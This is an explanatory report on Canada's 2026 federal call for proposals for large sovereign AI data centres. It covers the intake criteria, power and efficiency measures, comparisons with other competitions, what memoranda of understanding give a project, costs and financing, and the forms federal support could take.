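# Canada's 2026 call for proposals for large sovereign AI data centres

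## What is a sovereign AI data centre, and why did Canada want more of them?

On January 15, 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department responsible for industrial and research policy, invited Canadian firms and consortia to submit proposals by February 15 for "sovereign" artificial intelligence data centres with planned capacities above 100 megawatts. According to the call's web page, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, ISED would select projects by competition and could then sign memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are non-binding statements of shared intent, with the firms or consortia behind them. The call itself offered no funding.

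### What an AI data centre contains

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use remotely. An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in its chips. Training or running an AI model takes vast numbers of simple multiplications, most of which can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, do this much faster than the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in an office server. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

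GPUs are usually used in groups. The largest models are too big for any one chip, so they are split across many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, expensive hardware sits idle. ISED's *Program guide* for a planned national supercomputer therefore requires applicants to describe the GPUs, CPUs, memory, storage and the "interconnect" that links the chips, along with the cooling and power they need. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling systems that remove it also use electricity and sometimes a lot of water.

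The company that owns a data centre doesn't always own the chips inside it. Some operators buy GPUs and sell computing time on them. Others rent out powered, cooled space to tenants who bring their own machines, which is called co-location. Every proponent had to complete ISED's intake form for *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, which included a question about which of the two they planned to do. The choice affects who controls the computing, since an operator that only rents out space may have little say over what tenants do with their chips.

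### Why megawatts?

Developers usually describe a data centre's size by how much power it can draw. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, like litres per minute for water. A site that drew 100 MW continuously for a year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. A chip count would go out of date quickly, because owners replace GPUs with newer models but keep the same substation and power line. In *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals*, a report for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic, Hemmadi (2025) listed periodic chip replacement among the risks that federal planners meant to take into account.

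A standard data centre needs five to ten megawatts of power, while a very large AI centre typically needs more than 100, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in BetaKit's January 2026 technology-news report *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada*. One project at the call's threshold would need as much power as ten to twenty standard data centres.

Only part of a site's electricity reaches its computers. That part is the IT load. The rest runs chillers, pumps, fans and lights, or disappears as losses in transformers and backup batteries. Engineers express the relation between the two as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

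PUE = total facility power ÷ IT load

A 100 MW facility with a PUE of 1.25 has 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW for computers and uses the other 20 MW for overhead. At a PUE of 1.1, the same grid connection would power about 91 MW of computers. Cold outside air reduces the power needed for cooling, which is the physical basis for the federal government's frequent claim that Canada's climate is an advantage. PUE measures only overhead, so a hall of obsolete GPUs can have as good a PUE as a hall of new ones.

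Two developers can both announce "100 MW" when one means the whole facility and the other means only the IT load. At a PUE of 1.25, the second site will need 125 MW of electricity and will hold a quarter more computing equipment than the first. ISED set its threshold by "total planned capacities" and did not specify on the call page which figure counted, although the intake form asked for each separately. The word "planned" also allows for a project that opens small and grows.

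A data centre's size in megawatts also gives a rough idea of its cost. The law firm Torys, in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), cited estimates from the investment company Brookfield of about $10 million per megawatt to build a very large data centre and more than $30 million per megawatt for its computing equipment. (Torys did not specify Canadian or US dollars.) At those prices, a 100 MW project would cost more than $4 billion, about three-quarters of it for equipment that will age much faster than the building.

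In the simplest sense, a "sovereign" data centre is one located in Canada and under Canadian control. The exact meaning is disputed, and companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. For example, Microsoft, an American firm, pledged to protect Canada's "digital sovereignty" alongside a $7.5-billion expansion of its AI data centres.

### Federal policy in January 2026

The call added to a group of programmes that were already funded. In Budget 2024, Justin Trudeau's government set aside $2 billion over five years for AI compute, and that summer it consulted more than 1,000 people and organizations on how to spend it. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the resulting Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy on December 5, 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024), the news release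 for the launch, divides the $2 billion into three parts.

Up to $700 million went to the AI Compute Challenge, which supports commercial data centres. Companies, industry consortia and industry-university partnerships can apply, and ISED asks them on its *AI Compute Challenge* page to offer Canadian firms substantial capacity at competitive rates. ISED accepts applications continuously and favours projects that can add capacity soon. It has a secondary interest in Canadian-made chips, servers and networking equipment. Developers could therefore already apply for federal money in January 2026, but if Brookfield's estimates are roughly right, the Challenge's entire budget would have covered less than a fifth of the cost of one 100 MW site.

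Up to another $1 billion was for public supercomputing. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing prepared in June 2026 for the minister to use in Parliament, lists $705 million for a large Canadian-owned supercomputer, $95 million for a smaller secure facility under two federal agencies, and $200 million for quicker additions to existing public machines and research infrastructure.

The remaining $300 million went to the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of the compute bills of small and medium-sized Canadian companies. Those who took part in the consultation had complained of high prices and too little domestic capacity, as ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* page recounts. The fund works on the price while the other two parts add capacity. (A later top-up of $700 million brought it to $1 billion, as Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned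 clouds*, reported.)

The Trudeau government had planned a much bigger programme. In its fall economic statement of December 2024, it committed $15 billion in loans and equity to data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, and hoped this would generate $45 billion in projects. It never launched the scheme, Hemmadi reported, and Mark Carney's government did not revive it in its first budget, on November 4, 2025.

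In *Budget 2025* (2025), Carney's government instead proposed $925.6 million over five years for "large-scale sovereign public AI infrastructure". Adding this to the earlier $2 billion would count much of the money twice, because $800 million of it came from funds the government had already provisioned. MobileSyrup's *2025 federal budget proposes $1 billion go towards boosting Canadian AI* (2025) traced that $800 million to Budget 2024. The amount equals the $705 million for the supercomputer plus the $95 million for the secure facility, so the 2025 announcement appears to be the old supercomputing money with about $126 million added. Little of the money was for immediate use. The budget's cost table lists $946 million for AI, including a small programme of AI statistics, and $677 million of that falls in the fiscal year 2028–29.

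The budget passage that led to the January call had no dollar figure. The Government of Canada announced that Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, would talk to companies, "identify new promising AI infrastructure projects" and sign MOUs with their proponents. It also said it intended to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal Crown corporation that invests in infrastructure alongside private capital, invest in AI projects. The bank has $45 billion to work with, so federal financing was possible, but Solomon received no new capital for his negotiations. Hemmadi read the budget as a plan for the government to spur construction by buying compute while avoiding large outlays on the buildings, partly out of caution about an AI bubble.

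### A commercial call and a public machine

Three months after the call for data centres, the government opened a second competition with a confusingly similar name and purpose, the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). SCIP funds the public supercomputer in the 2024 strategy and took applications from April 15 to June 1, 2026. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* page lists about $890 million in available funding over seven fiscal years to design, build and operate the system.

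Only a non-profit organization or a post-secondary institution incorporated in Canada can lead a SCIP application, though for-profit companies may join as partners in a consortium (Torys, 2026). ISED expected to choose one lead recipient, either a single organization or a consortium. In its January call, by contrast, ISED addressed firms and consortia, expected commercial facilities with many paying customers, and was open to several projects.

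The legal commitments also differ. The successful SCIP applicant signs a contribution agreement, a contract under which the department reimburses or advances eligible costs, but ISED warned applicants that it could commit nothing until Parliament had approved the funds. The January proponents were competing for only a non-binding document about possible support, and they had to certify that any project costs were at their own risk.

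SCIP and the data centres sought in the January call would serve overlapping but different groups of users. SCIP is for academic researchers and for companies doing research and development, and a separate organization will provide training and user support. ISED wants SCIP's hardware delivered and significant services available within about 18 months of a signed agreement. A start-up that wants to test a new model might get time on a SCIP machine. A bank that wants to run a customer-service system around the clock for years would normally buy capacity from a commercial provider, and the January call aimed to increase the supply of Canadian ones.

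### The government's reasons

Dependence on American companies came up most often. The federal government, for example, keeps its data partly in its own ageing facilities and partly with the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and others. Hemmadi reported that the innovation department estimated it would take up to three years to move its own computing off Amazon Web Services. The only likely alternatives were other "hyperscalers", the industry's term for the handful of giant cloud companies.

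Officials had two fears about foreign governments, and these call for somewhat different remedies. The first is that a foreign government could compel a provider to hand over Canadian data. Solomon addressed this in November 2025, when he insisted that sensitive government data remain under Canadian law, out of reach of foreign coercion. The second is that a foreign government could have the service restricted or cut off. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the broader plan published in June 2026, raises this danger. Building a data centre in Canada does not by itself remove either danger if the company that runs it is subject to another country's courts, so the working definition should cover control as well as location.

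The federal government had already helped pay for computing at a data centre that was in Canada but built by an American company. In December 2024 it awarded $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models, to help it buy compute at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. CoreWeave, which is based in New Jersey, built the centre, and other Canadian AI companies were also to use it.

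Canadian ownership is only a partial remedy. The government conceded in its June strategy that factories abroad make almost all GPUs, so a foreign state could still interrupt the supply of new chips to a wholly Canadian operator. The harm would take longer to appear, since the installed machines would keep running. BetaKit reported that experts have warned an entirely Canadian supply chain may be hard to achieve.

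ISED put economic growth at the top of the call page, saying businesses need compute to seize opportunities from AI. Solomon, announcing the call on LinkedIn, paired growth with sovereignty and the use of Canadian partners and supply chains. Growth is a reasonable argument for more data centres but a weaker one for sovereign data centres, because a Canadian manufacturer can also raise its productivity with compute from a nearby American-owned site. The government partly acknowledged this in June, when it cited analysis that Canada's commercial users would need 5.5 gigawatts (5,500 MW) of AI compute by 2030. It expected hyperscalers to deliver much of that and welcomed their investment where it brings clear benefits to Canadians. Canadian ownership could also keep profits, expertise and intellectual property in the country and bring orders to Canadian suppliers, though ISED did not quantify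 any of these benefits in the call.

The department also wanted capacity for researchers and Canadian firms, and it asked for facilities that would serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients". But commercial operators charge market prices, and the owner of a multi-billion-dollar site has good reason to prefer one large tenant on a long contract to many small ones. A university laboratory or a ten-person company will benefit only if the added supply eventually lowers prices, the operator reserves space for small users, or someone else pays part of the bill.

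These reasons do not fully explain why the government issued a public call instead of negotiating project by project, which the budget had empowered Solomon to do. Most likely, it needed a consistent way to compare many proposals. The day before the budget, Solomon said the government was seeing "dozens and dozens of data-centre term sheets", many with requests for federal backing. In its June briefing, ISED said the purpose of the call was to understand, compare and assess the opportunities, which is hard when each developer describes its project differently.

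## What did the call ask for, and how were proposals to be judged?

ISED opened the call to "qualifying Canadian firms and consortia", which had to email the department for an intake form and return it by February 15, 2026. It listed seven criteria: economic benefit, Indigenous participation, "sovereignty factors", energy, performance, readiness, and project cost and structure. The department said it would prefer projects that had a clear path to completion, included Indigenous participation, kept environmental harm low and made the most of Canadian partners and supply chains.

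ISED did not define "qualifying" or "Canadian". On the form, it asked lead applicants whether they were subsidiaries, where any parent company was, and what percentage each shareholder owned, but it set no limit on foreign shareholdings. Torys thought the form left open what types of organization could lead a project. If so, the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company could at least apply. It was also unclear how much sovereignty counted. Sovereignty was in the call's name and was one of the seven criteria, but the four preferences addressed it only through Canadian partners and suppliers.

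### The intake form

Proponents began with their company's history, finances and governance. They then answered seven yes-or-no questions about readiness:

- Will a Canadian-controlled organization hold majority control of the project?
- Will all the data that the project processes be domiciled in Canada?
- Does the proponent have electricity supply agreements, or is it negotiating them?
- Does it have water supply agreements, or is it negotiating them?
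- Does the site have its zoning and permits, or is that process under way?
- Has the proponent identified Canadian vendors for parts of the technology?
- Has it identified tenants?

A "no" did not rule a project out, and the proponent could explain it, though ISED allowed only 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) for all the explanations together. A company with a signed contract for 150 MW would tick the same "yes" box as one that had just opened talks with its utility. The question about Canadian control is a rough test, since a Canadian majority owner may still depend on foreign tenants and software.

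ISED then asked for the project's purpose, location and timetable. It wanted to know whether the project was still a concept or already under construction, and whether the schedule allowed for late equipment. Its example was gas turbines, which suggests officials expected some proponents to generate their own electricity.

The technical part began with the "technology stack", the layers of hardware and software that make up a computing service, from chips and cables to the programs that assign jobs to them. Proponents had to name any Canadian suppliers, say how far they had got in securing the equipment, and state whether they would own the GPUs or offer co-location. In a separate answer on sovereignty, they had to identify the facility's owners, its intended clients, and whoever would control or have access to the building and its data. Officials needed to read these answers together because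 a Canadian landlord could truthfully claim majority control of a project in which a foreign tenant owned every chip.

On energy, ISED asked for the total requirement, the sources and their carbon intensity, whether the site would connect to the grid, and what the proponent had done to secure power. It wanted an environmental account of the project's whole life, from buying equipment to disposing of it, including noise, water use and effects on biodiversity. It suggested five measures, of which PUE was one. Another was carbon usage effectiveness (CUE), the carbon emitted in powering the facility divided by the energy its computers use. For a site with a single source of electricity,

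CUE = PUE × carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity

A site with a PUE of 1.25 that runs on gas plants emitting 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour has a CUE of 0.5. On hydro power at 0.02 kilograms, the same site would have a CUE of 0.025, with no change in its PUE. Water usage effectiveness is the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing. The remaining measures were the share of energy from renewable sources and the share that the site reuses, for instance by heating nearby buildings.

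ISED set no target for any of them. Singapore's government set targets in its own contest for new data-centre capacity. According to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*, applicants must propose a PUE of 1.25 or better with the computers fully loaded and obtain a Platinum certificate under a national green-building scheme for data centres. A developer planning for a PUE of 1.5 could not compete in Singapore, but it could report that figure in a Canadian application, and officials would decide how much it mattered.

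Five short technical entries followed: IT load, facility size in megawatts, the number and type of GPUs, network throughput, and tier rating. The tier rating is an industry scale for how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails.

Proponents also gave the total capital cost and the cost of computing equipment, and proposed what the federal government should do, which ISED had left open. In one answer, they had to justify their need for federal support and explain how they would proceed without federal funding. It was hard to make both cases, because showing that a project could easily go ahead alone weakened the claim that it needed help, and a project that could not go ahead alone lacked a clear path to completion. The best answer was presumably that federal help would make the project larger or earlier, but that a smaller version would go ahead regardless. Officials would find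 that hard to check from 3,000 characters (about 500 words) written by the applicant.

Proponents listed their provincial support, financial partners and dealings with other federal programmes, then described the benefits to Canada, such as jobs, exports and intellectual property. A separate question covered Indigenous communities, including any ownership or co-development and what the proponent had done, or planned to do, to consult them. A signing officer certified that the information was true, that the company was not in default on any federal funding agreement, and that it had not hired anyone to seek funding in return for a fee that depended on approval. The officer also accepted that the company alone bore its project costs, including any engineering work it paid for while waiting for an answer.

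### What ISED planned to do with the forms

The department would choose projects "for future consideration" through a competitive process. It told applicants that it would use AI to help summarize their proposals, but did not name the system or say whether officials would also read each proposal in full. Summarizing is a narrower job than scoring, and the amount of reading was manageable, since fourteen of the answers were limited to 3,000 characters each, or about 7,000 words in all. But a summary could leave out important details. If an applicant wrote that its power agreement depended on a new transmission line, a summary that omitted this condition would make the project look more ready than it was.

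ISED could share the forms widely. On the call page, it listed Invest in Canada, the Canada Development Investment Corporation, the Canada Infrastructure Bank, Export Development Canada, the Major Projects Office, and provincial and municipal governments as possible recipients. The consent that applicants signed on the form also covered private firms, non-profits and other organizations. Sharing made sense because a federal department cannot supply electricity or rezone land by itself. But developers were letting ISED share details of their costs, sites and prospective tenants with bodies they might later have to bargain with.

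ISED could also refer projects outside the call's scope to the AI Compute Challenge or the infrastructure bank. The Challenge has money to invest, but an ISED spokesperson told BetaKit that the compute strategy, which includes the Challenge, would not fund projects under the call. A data centre too small for the call might therefore be referred to a programme that could fund it, while one that ISED selected would get a non-binding document.

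### Judging without published weights

ISED did not publish weights for the seven criteria, minimum scores, a budget, a decision date or the number of projects it would choose. In a news release of May 11, nearly three months after the deadline, the Government of Canada (2026) said it planned "a limited number" of projects and was "advancing work" on one of them with the telecommunications company Telus.

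The department was far more specific in April, when it opened SCIP, the competition for the public supercomputer. In the SCIP guide, ISED made Canadian control over the system's whole life a pass-or-fail test, whereas the January call let proponents leave the box for Canadian control unticked and explain why. For applications that passed, ISED would base 60 percent of the score on technical execution and 40 percent on meeting national priorities. Applicants also had to attach evidence of their energy supply, such as a purchase agreement or a letter from the utility, and ISED would treat an application without it as incomplete.

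BC Hydro, British Columbia's public electricity utility, held a competition at almost the same time for data centres seeking to connect to its system. Its *2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a presentation to applicants, assigns 30 percent of the marks to costs and benefits for the utility, 30 percent to data sovereignty, 20 percent to economic and community benefits, and 10 percent each to First Nations benefits and the environment. BC Hydro's applicants could therefore compare the value of improving different parts of their proposals, whereas ISED's applicants could not tell whether a strong Indigenous partnership would make up for a foreign shareholder or an unsigned power contract.

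BC Hydro also made speculative applications expensive by requiring security of $25,000 per megawatt, or $2.5 million for a 100 MW project, which applicants would forfeit if they withdrew after September 1. ISED asked for no deposit, so a company could enter a project it had little prospect of building just by filling in a form.

In its *AI Growth Zones* (2025) guidance, the UK government set minimum requirements instead of publishing weights for its criteria. Each site had to have at least 500 MW of power by 2030 and 100 acres of land by 2028. The government also asked for a letter from the grid operator or a documented plan for on-site generation. Like ISED, it asked what help applicants needed, but it warned that sites relying mainly on government to speed up a grid connection were unlikely to be viable. Canadian proponents received no comparable indication of what federal help was realistic.

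There are good reasons for ISED's loose approach. SCIP had one grant to award and BC Hydro had a limited amount of electricity to allocate, so both had to rank their applicants. ISED had no fixed amount to allocate and could sign with several proponents or none. It also had to compare very different proposals. One developer might want a loan for a hydro-powered site in Quebec, while another might want the government as a customer for a gas-powered one in Alberta. A single scoring formula would have compared these poorly and encouraged developers to tailor their proposals to it. These reasons don't explain why ISED gave no decision date or why it didn't ask for a letter from a utility, which a developer close to construction would probably have had already.

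The lack of published tests also made the results harder to scrutinize. The Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026) records that on April 23 a senator asked how many of the proposals were Canadian-controlled "end to end" and how the government was assessing foreign ownership. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, declined to comment on individual submissions, although giving a count would not have identified any proponent. He instead offered a definition: systems located and governed in Canada that keep data, operational control and decision-making in the country. Almost the same wording appears in the guide for SCIP, which opened two months after the data-centre call closed. Neither the call page nor the intake form included the definition, so proponents did not have it when they wrote their proposals.

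### What counted as 100 megawatts?

ISED did not specify whether its 100 MW threshold meant facility power or IT load. The distinction would not affect most proposals, but it would matter for a project whose facility power was above 100 MW and at most 100 MW multiplied by its PUE. At a PUE of 1.25, that range extends to 125 MW. A 110 MW facility, for example, would have an IT load of 88 MW, so it would qualify only if ISED counted the whole facility's power.

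The call referred to "total planned capacities." ISED set no minimum for a project's first phase and no deadline for reaching full capacity, so a developer could commit to 20 MW and treat the rest as an aspiration.

A project could apparently also combine several sites. On the form, ISED asked for the project's "location(s)" and the address of its largest portion, and the Telus project in British Columbia spans several sites. Developers sometimes have little choice but to use more than one. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) includes a question from a company that hoped to reach 400 MW. The utility replied that it would consider no more than 145 MW per site, but that the company could submit further applications for other sites.

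Whether several smaller buildings are as useful as one large one depends on the customer. Four 30 MW sites in different towns are a poor substitute for a 120 MW building for training a very large model, because distance slows the traffic between chips. For a bank, a hospital and a few hundred software companies running separate jobs, the four sites would do nearly as well, and a local power failure would stop only one site. ISED had asked for facilities that would serve a broad range of clients, so allowing clusters was reasonable, though it would have been better to explain this.

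### One month to apply

The application period contained 22 working days, and the deadline fell on a Sunday. On January 26, with less than three weeks left, Torys called the timeline "aggressive". The firm advised proponents to assess their competitiveness in every category and to show how their projects fitted the federal compute strategy and the government's new Buy Canadian Policy. It also told them to check provincial law, particularly in Ontario and Alberta, where new statutes were changing the terms for connecting data centres to the grid. Ontario had not yet published draft regulations under its statute, so proponents there had to demonstrate a clear path to completion without knowing the rules for grid connection.

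Another law firm's note, DLA Piper's *Government of Canada launches call for proposals* (2026), encouraged early preparation, including readiness assessments, plans for Indigenous engagement, financial modelling and supply-chain planning. It is dated February 5, ten days before the deadline, so a developer that began this work after reading it would have had little completed work to include on the form.

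The timetable therefore favoured projects already under way, which in practice meant companies that had land, a place in a utility's queue and staff experienced in dealing with the federal government. It put new consortia at a disadvantage, along with Indigenous partnerships, despite the stated preference for them, because a First Nation considering an ownership stake needs time to study the deal and consult its members. ISED reduced this disadvantage a little by accepting plans for consultation as well as steps already taken.

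Applicants to BC Hydro's contest, which gave them about 30 days, made similar complaints. BC Hydro recorded that an adviser to one applicant asked for 60 more days, arguing that this would bring more and better proposals. Another applicant asked for 60 to 90 more days, citing its partnerships and the benefits to its community. BC Hydro refused both requests and said it expected to hold another call in early 2028. The applicants had an interest in getting extensions, but other governments have allowed more time. Singapore's contest, for at least 200 MW of new capacity, ran for four months from December 1, 2025 and followed long discussions with industry, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*.

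ISED's deadline is easier to defend than BC Hydro's because ISED asked for much less. It required no engineering drawings, feasibility studies or letters of credit, and developers had been sending the government term sheets since before the November budget. A company that could not describe its site and power supply within a month was probably years from construction. Companies that missed the deadline lost little, since the call offered no money and ISED was accepting applications to the AI Compute Challenge on an ongoing basis. The short deadline may have hurt ISED more. The department wanted to understand what Canada's developers could build, but a one-month call was most likely to reach those who were already prepared, many of whom had probably been in touch with Ottawa before.

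## What does a memorandum of understanding give a project?

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) under the January call recognizes a developer as a participant in talks with the federal government. ISED wrote on the intake form, as quoted by Torys, that the purpose would be "to explore mechanisms to enable the establishment" of a large sovereign data centre. These mechanisms are forms of support such as loans or purchase contracts, and Torys found little information about how a project with an MOU would obtain any of them. An ISED spokesperson told BetaKit in January that the MOUs are not contracts and that the department had not yet allocated funding to any proposal.

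The government can sign an MOU and later decline to lend, buy or contribute anything. A developer could likewise sign, then halve its project, sell it, or rent the whole building to a foreign tenant, and the government would have no contract to enforce. If ministers want lasting Canadian control, or space reserved for small firms, they will have to write those conditions into a later funding or purchase agreement.

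An MOU still has some practical value. DLA Piper expected the two sides to use it to explore support and to coordinate between levels of government. Coordination helps when a project needs a federal loan, a provincial power connection and a municipal permit at about the same time, because each body may be waiting for the others to commit. A public signing would also show suppliers and investors that officials had chosen the project over others, but a bank can't count an MOU as income. The initiative is ambitious, but its legal terms are weaker than DLA Piper's phrase "a major federal commitment" suggests.

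Announcements can sound firmer than they are. *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C.* (Hemmadi, 2026), which covered the first project to emerge from the call, described only talks, with no final deal and no disclosed amount or terms. The Government of Canada said in its release that day that it had not yet committed or distributed any funding.

### The Cohere award

Cohere, the Toronto AI developer, has had both a binding federal award and an MOU, and the award came before the January call. In December 2024, Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute* (2024) described an investment of up to $240 million, the first under the new $2-billion compute strategy. More than three months later, on March 20, 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it had finalized the investment. The federal share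 was at most a third of a $725-million project.

The money went to Cohere, a customer of the data centre, rather than to CoreWeave, which built it. ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* statement on the award calls Cohere an "anchor tenant", a large early customer whose contract helps a builder raise money. The contribution was for Cohere's project, but it also gave CoreWeave a more dependable customer.

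Cohere's MOU came later, on August 19, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the MOU's purpose as helping to build the country's AI ecosystem and the government's internal AI services. Such a document can lead to contracts, but it did not itself provide money that Cohere could use to pay CoreWeave.

The source of the $240 million also affects what the January proponents can hope for. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), Chrystia Freeland said the money was part of the $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge. ISED later stated that Cohere receives it through the Strategic Response Fund, formerly the Strategic Innovation Fund. Most likely, the money came from the Challenge's budget and the fund provided the legal agreement, which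 would have left $460 million of the Challenge for other applicants.

ISED said the $2-billion compute strategy would not pay for projects under the call. That does not rule out a federal contribution from another source, such as the Strategic Response Fund, which also supports other kinds of industrial project. Hemmadi named the fund in May 2026 as one place where the government had money for AI infrastructure.

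### What 100 megawatts costs

The estimates that Torys cited, roughly $10 million per megawatt for the building and $30 million for its equipment, come from Brookfield's *Infrastructure outlook* (2025). Brookfield doesn't specify the currency either, but the outlook is for international investors, so the figures are almost certainly in US dollars.

Two Canadian loans support that reading. IPE Real Assets reported a $450-million construction loan for a 54 MW expansion in Cambridge, Ontario, or about $8.3 million per megawatt. In Montreal, the Quebec pension manager La Caisse lent $240 million against a 21 MW site, or about $11.4 million per megawatt, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pension fund backs AI-ready, hydro-powered Montreal data centre with $240 million loan*. Loans normally cover only part of a building's cost. If Brookfield's $10 million per megawatt were in Canadian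 dollars, La Caisse would have lent more than the whole cost of a typical building. If it is in American dollars, the cost is about $14.1 million Canadian per megawatt, and the two loans cover 59 and 81 percent of it. This comparison is only a rough check, because a small city site may cost more per megawatt than a very large one.

At the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026), US$0.71 to the Canadian dollar, the costs of a 100 MW site are:

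| | US dollars | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Computing equipment | $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $4 billion | $5.6 billion |

How much of this a developer must raise depends on who owns the chips. Bell rents its new AI data centres to "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in selling GPU time, while Telus buys chips for its own cloud service. For a 100 MW data centre, a landlord would need to raise about $1.4 billion, and its tenants would raise the rest. An operator that owned everything would need four times as much.

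### Why builders prefer large customers

Few companies can pay sums like these from their own cash, so most borrow. Lenders want to know who will be paying for the computing in ten years, and the strongest assurance a company can give them is a long contract, signed before construction, with a customer that is very unlikely to fail.

The Cambridge loan fits this pattern. CPP Investments, which invests Canada's national pension money, and Deutsche Bank each provided half. According to Related Digital (2025), one of the developers, the partners had already signed a long-term lease for the site with a leading GPU-focused cloud provider. CoreWeave, whose data centre is in the same town, fits that description. If it is the tenant, its contract with Cohere probably made the lenders more confident that the rent would be paid, and federal money indirectly supported the loan.

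Brookfield's infrastructure business operates similarly. According to New Project Media's *EARNINGS* report on the company, the vast majority of its data-centre leases are long-term contracts with investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Brookfield typically borrows about 70 percent of the money. It expects to earn 9 to 10 percent of a building's cost each year, and it aims to sell at a price that gives the buyer a return of 5.5 to 6 percent.

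A tenant's credit affects the gap between those two returns. Suppose a building costs $1 billion and brings in $95 million a year after expenses. A buyer who accepts a 5.75 percent return because the rent is reliable will pay $95 million ÷ 0.0575, or about $1.65 billion. If the tenants are start-ups and buyers want a hypothetical 8 percent to make up for the risk, the same building with the same rent would sell for about $1.19 billion. The developer's gain would fall from about $650 million to $190 million, and the lender would have a less valuable building as security.

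A start-up with two years of cash can't credibly promise to pay ten years of rent. It also can't easily outbid a larger company, because builders currently have more potential customers than space. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) quotes Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab as saying that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." A builder has good financial reasons to choose an established foreign firm with a strong credit rating over a Canadian start-up short of cash.

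Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the $2-billion compute strategy, described the start-ups' position to Scott as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The start-ups need computing power to grow into companies that a lender would trust, but builders want customers that lenders already trust. A new data centre in Canada doesn't solve this by itself, because it could be fully financed and fully leased without having any Canadian start-ups as customers.

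### The forms federal help could take

Federal bodies could change this calculation in several ways. ISED has not promised any of them to the call's proponents as a group.

| Form of help | Likely provider | What the project would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of compute | Federal departments that need it | A customer with excellent credit |
| Revenue guarantee | Federal government | A minimum income if sales fall short |
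| Contribution to costs | ISED, through the Strategic Response Fund | Less to borrow |
| Loan or investment | Canada Infrastructure Bank | Long-term capital |
| Export credit | Export Development Canada | Loans or insurance linked to foreign sales |
| Help with permits | Major Projects Office, with other governments | Fewer delays |

Government purchases have the clearest support. A senior official told Hemmadi in November 2025 that Ottawa would work out the right incentives with each project and mentioned two possibilities, a revenue guarantee and an offtake agreement for the government's own use. An offtake agreement here is a contract to buy a project's future computing capacity. Under a revenue guarantee, the government would pay only if the operator's income fell below an agreed level, and might get no computing in return.

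The government's own needs limit how much it can buy. Solomon said keeping sensitive data secure would "require some data centres" and the government would take part, but it was not there "to necessarily support a huge industry". John Watson, who heads Bell's business division, called on governments to do more by committing to buy from Canadian-owned providers and offering tax incentives to companies that did the same.

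Simon Ahdoot, chief executive of the Montreal computing company Hypertec, argued that government should not fund data centres directly because plenty of private money is available for AI. He suggested that it underwrite borrowing by developers or their customers, which would lower interest rates. If the government guarantees a developer's loan, it takes on the risks of late construction, bad management and a lack of tenants. If it guarantees a customer's payments instead, a builder that never finishes the data centre has no claim on the guarantee.

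The Canada Infrastructure Bank has capital to invest, but a large AI site would be an unusually big project for it. *CIB Market update year end 2025 2026* (2026) reports that by March 31, 2026 the bank had invested $18.6 billion in 112 projects with a total cost of $54.8 billion. That is about a third of the cost, and the average project cost roughly $490 million. A 100 MW data centre at $5.6 billion would cost more than eleven times as much. A third of that would be about $1.9 billion, a tenth of everything the bank had invested since it began. The bank could take a smaller share or finance only the building. Its loans have to be repaid, so they are most useful to a project that already has customers.

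Export credit is a less obvious fit, because Export Development Canada lends to and insures Canadian companies that sell abroad. ISED listed it among the bodies that might see the proposals but did not explain what it would do for a data centre in Canada. It might help an operator that sells computing time to foreign customers, or a Canadian equipment maker that wants to use the project to win orders elsewhere. The first use fits poorly with the call, because computing capacity sold abroad is unavailable to Canadian clients.

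The Major Projects Office, which the government set up to speed up approval of large projects, could help a developer deal with several regulators at once. This would cost little and could save months, but federal officials cannot grant a project electricity. Solomon said the provinces must decide how much power to give data centres.

The government also subsidizes customers through the AI Compute Access Fund. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government raised its share to 80 percent of a company's costs when the company buys from a sovereign provider. On an eligible bill of $1 million, the customer would pay $200,000. The subsidy helps small companies pay, but a lender financing a building for ten years or more would want to know what they will do when it ends.

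### Budget 2026's promise of 500 megawatts

Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on November 5, 2026, promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of sovereign compute "through new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements". A backstop is a promise to cover the loss if another party fails to pay. The government expects these tools to draw in private capital and expand capacity.

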